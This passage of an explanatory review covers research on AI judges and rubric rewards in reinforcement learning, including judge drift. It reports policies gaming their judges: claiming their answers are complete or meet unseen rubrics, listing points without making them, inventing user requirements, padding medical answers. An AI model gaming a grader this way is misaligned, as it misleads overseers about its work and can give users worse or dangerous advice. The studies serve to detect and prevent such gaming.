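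This policy also did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. On creative writing it beat the benchmark's standard opponent about 90% of the time, a higher rate than much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 achieved, but on harder technical prompts it won only 39% of the time. Policies based on two other models did much worse on the benchmark, so the starting model seems to matter. The reference judge's instructions already included warnings against such manipulation, and the researchers added more aimed at this trick, but it still worked on the judge.

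Judges that compare two answers were no harder to game. A policy trained with a reasoning judge of this type won 91% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard and 86% of those on harder prompts. It had learned to add requirements that the user never set and that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real and mark down the other answer for ignoring them.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective at producing policies that the reference scores highly. That is true, but it is little use if the policies also fool the reference. In their other experiments, reasoning judges that had not copied the reference's reasoning led to ordinary gaming, in which the policies deceived only the training judge. A judge that learns to reason like the reference may also acquire its weaknesses, so that an attack on one works on the other. Copying can't be the full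 explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also deceived even though it had no part in the training.

The researchers also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43, 200 or 980 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before scoring. Policies got the lowest reference scores with the shortest reasoning and the highest with the longest. Given what the highest-scoring policy had learned, this is not clear evidence that longer reasoning made the answers better. Nobody had people rate the policies' answers over the course of training, so the study can't show whether reasoning judges helped before the policies came to rely on the trick.

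Rubrics did not stop policies from gaming the non-reasoning judges. In one experiment, the reference wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a 14-billion-parameter judge used these rubrics both during its own training and while training the policies. The judge's agreement with the reference rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still gamed it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose exploitation rate stayed flat with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. One difference is that their judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion, and a refusal, however well defended, would have met few of them. Another is that their runs ended before step 500, while the surge in the other study came after step 700. Steps aren't directly comparable because the two studies use different amounts of data per step, but a flat rate in a short run doesn't rule out gaming in a longer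 one.

### Answers written for the grader

Self-praise also appears when nobody set out to reward it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a case in *OPD Before RL*. They trained small policies on science questions with Qwen3-32B, an open model, as the judge. Before reinforcement learning, the policies learned to imitate a larger model's answers. The larger model could see each question's rubric and had been told to score as highly as possible.

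As training went on, the policy wrote more and more about its own answers. By step 600, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of its answers as containing claims that they were correct or met the rubric. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

In one example, the question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy gave no derivation, but wrote that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric, which the policy had never been shown. The judge awarded full marks. A policy trained by another method wrote out formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

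The judge treated a statement about the content as the content itself, a mistake that resembles the errors Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued. But it could tell the two apart, since it did so once its instructions required it. Almost all of the fall in the score came from the judge's new verdicts, and a separate check of its quotations lowered the average by only another 0.02. So the same model can be a weak or a fairly strong judge of the same answers, depending on its instructions.

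The wrong marks also left the policy with less to learn from. At step 600, all eight answers to a question got full marks 41.2% of the time. In those groups, the rubric scores gave GRPO no signal favoring a real derivation over an empty claim.

Wang, Shi and colleagues think the habit may have started with the larger model's answers. That model was told not to mention the rubric, but its answers may still have included remarks about how complete they were. The policy would have learned these by imitation, and reinforcement learning would have strengthened them whenever the judge took them as proof. A policy that had already learned the habit wouldn't have to discover it during reinforcement learning, which would fit with the CHERRL experiments, where policies took more than 450 steps to start exploiting self-praise.

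The researchers also tried asking the larger model to write a complete answer, without telling it to maximise its score. The policy then learned to trick the judge differently, by writing instructions for an answer. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it listed points to discuss and examples to provide, without discussing or providing them, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. After 896 steps, a search for such lists flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Viswanathan and colleagues had seen something similar in their early trials.

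Policies that instead learned from the larger model by matching its word-by-word predictions on their own drafts showed little of either habit. After reinforcement learning, the search for self-praise flagged only 1.7% of their answers, and regrading barely changed their score (0.894 to 0.889). This is good evidence that they avoided these particular tricks, but weaker evidence that they avoided gaming altogether, because the researchers regraded only answers containing phrases they already knew to look for.

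Other teams have reported similar behaviour. *AdvancedIF* (He and colleagues, 2025), cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, reports that models wrote long evaluations of their own work, which fooled rubric-based judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues list further reports of self-praise, flattery and padding from training runs in which nobody had planted a bias. These reports show that the behaviour occurs with more than one judge and training method. They don't show how common it is, because researchers are more likely to describe an interesting failure than a run in which nothing happened.

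## Can a rubric be gamed when it is applied correctly?

A better judge leaves a policy fewer mistakes to exploit, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. A policy may then earn all its points fairly and still give worse answers. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues gave 500 prompts to the medical policy trained with the strong judge and to the untrained model, then compared their answers. The panel of three leading models judged each pair twice, once with the prompt's rubric and once without any rubric.

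The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when grading without it. Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
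| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but worse overall. The science policies' overall rating also fell, by 1.65 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

### What the points are for

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. They used a model to sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Most of these require a particular fact or a list of items, and others require a safety disclaimer or a clear style. Absence-based criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%.

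They say the imbalance arises because desirable content is easy to list. A rubric writer can name the facts a good answer should include, but can't name every way an answer might mislead, ramble or sound too certain. Clinical examination checklists can have a similar bias towards thoroughness.

Some of the imbalance was deliberate, however. The rubrics came from a dataset described in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for which several models proposed criteria and then added harder ones. Medical prompts averaged more than 30 criteria each. The team left out penalties because a policy trained with them scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 for one trained without them. The team attributes the lower score to judges' poor accuracy in grading negative criteria. In HealthBench's own physician-written rubrics, absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight.

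An invented case shows how the imbalance can reward worse advice. A patient on warfarin hit their head this morning, feels fine and asks whether they need to do anything. They should go to an emergency department today, because warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely and symptoms can appear late. The untrained model gives that advice and the reason in three sentences.

The trained policy's answer starts with several paragraphs on concussion, warning symptoms and hospital tests. It recommends ibuprofen for any headache, which is dangerous because ibuprofen further raises the patient's risk of bleeding. The advice to go to hospital comes only near the end.

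| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises going to an emergency department today | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| States that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding in the skull | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lists at least four warning symptoms | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mentions that the hospital may do a CT scan | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mentions a blood test of how quickly blood clots | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Includes a reminder that online advice can't replace a doctor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
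| Contains no incorrect medical advice | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21** | **12** | **19** |

The judge has marked every item correctly, yet the worse answer scores 0.90 and the better one 0.57. The worse answer loses 2 points for recommending ibuprofen but earns 4 for listing the symptoms. A second dangerous mistake would not lower its score, since the policy has already lost the only points for accuracy. Putting the urgent advice last doesn't lower the score either, because no criterion mentions the order. The rubric's writer could add a criterion against ibuprofen, but only after thinking of that particular mistake.

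### Longer answers with more errors

The changes during training fit this explanation. The weighted share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

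Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims, not from a higher error rate.

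This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline.

Their comparison with HealthBench doesn't settle the question either. The same trained policy answered HealthBench questions, and the panel again judged the answers with and without rubrics. Both methods produced a clear winner on 718 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of these when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 57% when it didn't. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues regard these weaker effects as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the policy wasn't trained on those rubrics, and the panel didn't use them when grading without a rubric, so they can't explain why quality fell less. A more likely reason is that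 the policy's answers to these questions grew by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.8 on the original prompts.

### Changing the reward

Two later studies provide more direct evidence by changing the answers or the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a test with no training, in which researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Merely rephrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point.

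| Edit | Change in reward |
| --- | --- |
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

A policy could therefore drop its key recommendation, name one more item and come out ahead.

The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's usual criteria, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in a long text. Some of the fall may come from the choice of judge, because the score fell less when the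 judge was from the same model family as the training judge.

The researchers blame adding up separate points for each criterion, which lets a policy make up for missing the one decision that matters by meeting several easy criteria. To test this, they grouped the criteria without rewording them, so that a policy earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. So the lack of penalties can't be the whole explanation, although the two causes can easily work together, as they do in the warfarin case.

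Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested the missing penalties more directly. They describe ordinary rubric rewards as measuring recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes, but not precision, the share of the answer's content that is both correct and necessary. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model as Mahmoud and colleagues on the same medical prompts. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one only 10.6% of the time. When the reward also included precision, the trained model covered a similar share of the rubric and won 68.0% of the time.

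This is good evidence that rewarding coverage alone caused the damage. But GPT-5.4 used the grading prompt from the earlier study, which covers correctness and unnecessary content, so a policy trained for precision should do well on it. However, Ryu and colleagues report that judges also preferred their policy to the untrained model under different prompts.

### Should the grading without a rubric decide?

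That prompt makes the original finding less surprising. Conciseness is one of its five qualities, and under its instructions a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. Even its correctness scale depends on length, because it is based on the number of errors: 7 for none, 5 for one or two, and 3 for three or four. If an answer triples in length at the same error rate, its correctness score falls.

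Counting errors is reasonable for medical advice, since each false claim could harm the patient. How much weight to give conciseness is more debatable. A worried patient may want three sentences, while a doctor may prefer a thorough list and skip the parts they already know.

The verdict can also depend on which model is the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two models to compare answers from before and after training, without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answers.

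| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The judges gave almost opposite verdicts in science, so at least one of them is unreliable there. In writing, both nearly always preferred the trained policy. The claim that rubric training makes answers worse is therefore best supported in medicine and should not be extended to every subject.

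Grading without a rubric can also miss faults. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), three models met 87.5% to 100% of the criteria for following instructions and format in clinical tasks, but only 28.5% to 44.8% of those for clinical reasoning and safety. The researchers argue that a judge comparing whole answers would probably find all three models fluent and plausible, and overlook the missing points. They didn't test this, but it is a good reason to keep the rubric and add other checks.

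### What human experts preferred

No humans compared the medical policy's answers with the untrained model's. Mahmoud and colleagues had checked their panel against experts, but only on individual criteria, which doesn't show whether experts would share the panel's overall preferences.

The best comparison by human judges comes from a different task, writing research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on this task, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared its plans with the untrained model's for 100 research goals, with three experts judging each goal, and preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of their judgments.

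| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

Much as in medicine, training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. Here, though, the experts thought the added thoroughness was worth the complexity.

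Several features of the training probably helped. Plans had grown much longer in early experiments, so Goel and colleagues penalised any plan over 750 words. The judge passed a rubric item only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, including ones against overlooked flaws and wasted effort. The team used the version of the model from step 100, because a stronger judge stopped confirming the gains after about step 120. The study shows that people can prefer the results of rubric training when developers take such precautions, but not what the experts would have thought without the precautions or whether doctors would judge medical answers the same way.

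### Defects in generated rubrics

Language models usually write the rubrics used for training, because paying experts to write tens of thousands of them would be too expensive. Reviewers tend to approve of these rubrics. For *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a medical model, a senior medical student checked 130 filtered pairs of questions and rubrics and rejected four. In the study of research plans, experts rated 84% of rubric items as necessary. But it is easier to spot a bad criterion than to notice a missing one, so these reviews may be weak evidence that the rubrics are complete.

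*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common defects in rubrics. A generated rubric may omit an essential criterion. In the paper's example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A criterion may also be too vague. For example, if it asks for a definition of convergence without stating what a correct definition contains, an answer with a wrong definition can pass. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that supervision by doctors reduced gaming caused by vague rubric items.

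To measure the effect of such defects, Yang and colleagues tested generated rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Using rubrics that a small Gemini model wrote directly from the question, the judge picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average across nine tests, and only 53.7% on a set of reasoning problems, where guessing would give 50%. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was also a small model, so some of the errors may have been its own. But the rubrics clearly mattered. A model that can solve a problem can write the correct answer into the criteria, and on JudgeBench, the group of tests that includes those reasoning problems, the same judge was right 62.1% of the time with the Gemini model's rubrics and 85.4% with those from GLM-5.1.

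### Tasks that cannot be done

A rubric written by a model may also be wrong about what a good answer is. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection, so an honest answer has to explain that the evidence doesn't support an exact figure. But one criterion in a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks for a probability of 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and an honest one scored 36.

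The researchers repeated this test with 150 questions and rubrics from 11 models. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible, and a smaller model graded it alongside an honest answer. Opus 5 then checked that answer against a prepared list of what the evidence did and did not support. A rubric failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. Rubrics from three Claude models failed most often when the evidence was insufficient, on 52% to 60% of those questions, but never failed when the question rested on a false premise.

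Qin and colleagues also tried a generic rubric, which rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging, on 45 especially hard questions. It failed 64% of the time, and the rubrics written by seven of the 11 models failed at least as often. The researchers suggest that specific criteria can guide an attacker towards the false claim, for example by requiring a number that the evidence doesn't contain. Rubrics based on the prepared lists never failed on these questions. That shows a better rubric is possible, though the result is partly circular because the researchers used the same lists to decide which answers were honest.

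The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks for dishonesty. On the same 45 rubrics and the same attacking answers, the failure rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 did the checking, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with GPT-5.6.

The attacker could also read the rubric, which a policy in training can't do. In a smaller test without an attacker, a model wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard questions without seeing the rubric. At least one answer was honest for 13 of the questions, and the highest-scoring answer to each of those 13 was honest. So a flawed rubric can still be good enough for choosing among a few ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning optimizes against the rubric far harder than this, and Qin and colleagues did not train a policy on their rubrics.

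## Do AI judges drift?

An AI judge's scores can lose their meaning over time, and researchers use the word "drift" for three different causes. Someone may replace the judge's model or reword its prompt, the people who set the standard may revise it after seeing more answers, or the answers may change until an old rubric no longer fits them. Unlike human observers, a judge with a fixed model and prompt doesn't get tired or grow careless when nobody is checking.

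A judge's grade for the same answer changes only when its model or prompt changes. When people revise their standard, an unchanged judge keeps applying the old one. When answers improve beyond what a rubric measures, every grade may be correct, but the grades no longer separate good answers from better ones.

### When someone changes the judge

Many developers pay another company to host the judge's model, and that company can update the model without changing its name. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a study that found that the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT behaved very differently. A new prompt can also change the judge's grading standard. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated a silent policy change by instructing the same judge, using the same 0-to-4 scale, to reserve 4 for flawless work and to choose the lower score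 when unsure between two.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how much the standard depends on the model. Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges built on models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 2,377 essays, three times each. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam marked from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English essays from an older public collection. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only the Portuguese essays because its provider restricted access partway through the study. Students wrote all the essays, so the results may not carry over to AI-written answers.

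On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge (Llama 3.3) averaged 30 points above the human grades and the harshest (Claude Sonnet 4.6) averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human grades, from 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, so a judge could take 200 points off every essay and its correlation would stay the same. A developer who chose a judge by correlation alone wouldn't know how many essays it would fail.

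The human grades came from websites that don't document who did the marking, so it is uncertain how harsh each AI judge was by an expert's standard. But the gaps between judges don't depend on those grades. Two trained people had marked each English essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but a fairer measure of spread was still 8 to 15 times as large for the judges.

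A judge's severity also depends on the task. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order from lenient to harsh, but rewording the English one changed the order considerably. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were harder on good essays than on weak ones, while on another set they did the opposite. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's severity once and assume it applies everywhere.

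### Five updates and two failed predictions

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. In the table, severity is the average difference between the judge's grades and the human grades, so a negative number means a harsher judge. Weighted kappa is a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

| Update | Severity | Change | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
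| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 to −40 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

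(The changes come from unrounded figures, so some differ by a point from the severities shown.)

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. They varied in direction, with one Sonnet update making the judge more lenient and the next making it much harsher. Because the judges ran on a hosted platform, some of each shift could have come from changes in how the platform served the models.

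Weighted kappa, which measures a judge's agreement with people, changed in four of the five updates, though only barely for Opus, and the result for Llama was inconclusive. This refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which an update changes a judge's severity but not its agreement with people, so that anyone monitoring agreement would miss it. But weighted kappa falls when a judge's scores move away from the human ones, so it partly measures severity. Correlation doesn't measure severity, and it rose slightly when an update made Sonnet 133 points harsher. A developer who monitored only correlation could therefore still miss a change in severity.

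Another prediction concerned halo, the tendency of an overall impression to affect the marks for separate qualities. A rater who likes an essay's argument may also mark its grammar too high. The planned test compared judges' marks on the Portuguese essays with human marks on some of the English ones, and the judges seemed to show slightly more halo. When Sunkavalli had the judges mark the same English essays on the same qualities as the human raters, they showed less halo than the humans did. On one set, the typical judge's halo score was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people, and on another it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

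There is no credible evidence that AI judges show more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli doesn't conclude that they show less, because the second comparison was made after the first result was known and the figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. Halo can still make separate marks misleading. Asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the halo among the six cheapest judges.

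### Why does scoring again not make a grade more accurate?

Averaging one judge's repeated scores, like averaging several raters' scores, reduces random error but leaves any consistent error in place. If *b* is the consistent error on an essay, σ² is the variance of the random part and *k* is the number of scorings, then

$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Suppose an essay deserves 600 and a judge's scores for it average 470, with a standard deviation of 43 points. The typical error is about 137 points for a single score, 132 for the average of three and 130 for the average of a hundred, because averaging reduces the random variation but not the judge's 130-point bias.

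The 43 points in this example match the audit's figure for random variation on the Portuguese essays. Judges also differed by about 64 points in overall severity and by about 59 in how they rated particular essays. Averaging three scores from the same judge would reduce the random variation from 43 points to 25, but would not reduce the differences between judges.

Nine of the 12 judges met the audit's standard for consistency with a single scoring, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's error was at least as large as the usual gap between two trained people. Much of the random variation came from temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Setting it to zero made scores more repeatable but changed each judge's average severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

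Majority voting has the same weakness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) had a small Qwen model choose the better of two answers in a test designed to mislead judges. The model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. It did worse than guessing, which limited what voting could gain, but stronger judges also tended to repeat their errors. Across the judges, predictions that treated the votes as independent were typically off by about 8 percentage points on this test, compared with less than 1 for predictions that allowed for shared errors.

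### A product that seems to get worse

In a hypothetical example, a travel company's AI assistant answers questions about bookings. An AI judge scores 1,000 answers a week from 0 to 100, and an answer passes at 70. One weekend, the company that hosts the judge updates the judge's model, and the new version scores every answer 5 points lower. Neither the assistant nor the customers' questions have changed.

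| Number of answers | Old judge | New judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 90, pass | 85, pass |
| 350 | 80, pass | 75, pass |
| 300 | 72, pass | 67, fail |
| 150 | 60, fail | 55, fail |
| **Pass rate** | **85%** | **55%** |

The average score has fallen by only 5 points, but the pass rate has fallen by 30, because many answers were just above the passing score. The company might undo a harmless change to the assistant or spend weeks looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Checking the new judge's rankings wouldn't reveal the problem, because it still puts the answers in the same order. An update that made the judge more lenient could do more harm, since it would hide a real decline.

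### Moved origin, changed order and lost resolution

Taking 5 points off every answer is the simplest thing an update can do. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish it from two worse failures. Their model of a judge is

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

where *z*(*x*) is the judge's assessment of qualities such as soundness and novelty, *w* is the weight on each quality, *b* is a constant and *g* converts the result into a score. An update can change *b*, which moves the origin of the scale. It can change *w*, which may put the answers in a different order. Or it can flatten *g*, so that different answers get the same score and the scale loses resolution.

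Suppose the old judge gave three research proposals 4, 6 and 8.

| | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old judge | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| New judge, moved origin | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| New judge, changed order | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| New judge, lost resolution | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If every score has risen by one point, subtracting a point restores the old scale. If the order has changed, so that A now scores above B, no adjustment that preserves the order of the scores can reverse them, and someone has to score the proposals again with a single judge. If every proposal gets a 7, no adjustment can recover the differences between them.

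Zhang and Yang tested three updates of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. They had saved the versions from before and after each update, so the results could not be due to a change in a hosting service, whereas those of Sunkavalli's audit might be. The judges scored proposals based on papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. The table shows the change in average score, in standard deviations, and the share of the top 30% of proposals that was replaced. Some would be replaced even if the same version scored the proposals twice, so the last column shows how much the turnover after the update exceeded that amount.

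| Update | Change in average | Top 30% replaced | Excess over rescoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen update mainly as a shift in the zero point of the model's scoring scale. A simple correction could undo most of the change in the average score, but it explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

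Gemma's average score may not have changed between versions, since the confidence interval for the change ran from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter. But the new version ranked the proposals differently. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest. This may be an improvement, because the new version was much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones in a smaller test set. Even so, its scores can't be mixed with the old version's.

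The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It could still distinguish between them, since it wrote specific comments on each and, when asked only to list defects, found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It failed when it turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores, and the scores didn't cluster this way when the judge reviewed code. The problem is therefore specific to a particular combination of model, prompt and task.

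The 59% overstates the Mistral update's effect on the selection, because scoring the proposals twice with the same version already replaced about 45% of the top group on average. The old judge was therefore a poor basis for selection too.

Three updates are too few to show which failure is most common, but they do show that newer judges aren't always stricter. Zhang and Yang also found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while a higher-tier DeepSeek model was more lenient than a cheaper one. Newer judges aren't necessarily more accurate either. Yang and colleagues found no significant improvement in any of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases, although moving from Qwen's smallest judge to the next size up clearly helped on two of four tests.

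### Changes outside the model

A judge's scores also depend on the criteria, and on the code that turns its verdicts into a result. One release of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. According to *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), applying the new criteria to 800 saved conversations changed 77 results, some to pass and others to fail. As a result, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

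The method of combining marks into a final grade can matter more than the choice of model. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes exams in which students answered questions in a chat. When the researchers regraded 40 attempts with a different judge, only 35% of the grades matched the originals exactly. To check whether the new model was the cause, they also regraded the attempts with the original model. Its new grades matched the originals only about a third of the time, but matched the other judge's grades 65% of the time. Calculating the final grades consistently removed half of the disagreement.

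*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that developers can't trace a change like this unless they record which judge and rubric produced each score.

### When people change the standard

Developers usually write grading criteria before they have read many outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic graders and saw that this order doesn't work well. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they learned which criteria they wanted by grading. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

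Some participants added a criterion when they came across a new kind of mistake. Others reinterpreted their existing criteria. In a task of extracting names from tweets, two people at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. A judge built on their first rule would now reject outputs they would accept.

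Later studies had similar results. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) found that 12 people with experience of AI judges discovered their criteria gradually while looking at scored examples. One wondered whether the list of criteria would ever be complete. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a teaching chatbot and kept revising its rubric with teaching experts.

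It is less clear whether such changes are improvements. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people refined their criteria after seeing outputs, but raises the possibility that they were only reacting to those particular examples. The outputs may have shown participants that the proper-noun rule was too strict, or participants may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depend on the outputs, but their study was too short to test this.

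Standards can also rise over a longer period. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. But in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often as before.

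The increase also appeared among the same voters over time, so the arrival of harsher voters can't fully explain it. Harder questions are another possible cause, but the share rose by 1.30 points a month even among easy English prompts. The researchers think people's expectations rose as better models appeared, but they can't confirm this because their data doesn't include the text of the prompts or show which other AI systems the voters had used.

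If they are right, a judge can become out of date without changing. A judge that matched people's idea of an acceptable answer in 2023 would have been too lenient a year later, though it might have been just as good at picking the better of two answers.

### When answers outgrow the rubric

As a model improves, its answers may eventually all meet a criterion that once separated good answers from bad ones. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a criterion saturated. It has no effect on training under GRPO, which uses only the differences in score within a group of answers, so some developers update rubrics during training. On a benchmark, saturated criteria make models look more alike than they are.

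Answers with equal marks can differ in quality. In *RuACT* (2026), a small Qwen model wrote eight answers to each of a set of medical questions. Of the criteria that all eight answers met, 71% showed differences between the answers when graded on a finer scale. Noise in the finer grades may account for some of these differences, but a yes-or-no item can't distinguish an adequate explanation from an excellent one.

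Like reward models, judges trained specifically for grading can become less accurate when the answers they grade move away from their training data. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so it was clear which was better. On hard mathematics problems, every judge did worse with the stronger models' answers.

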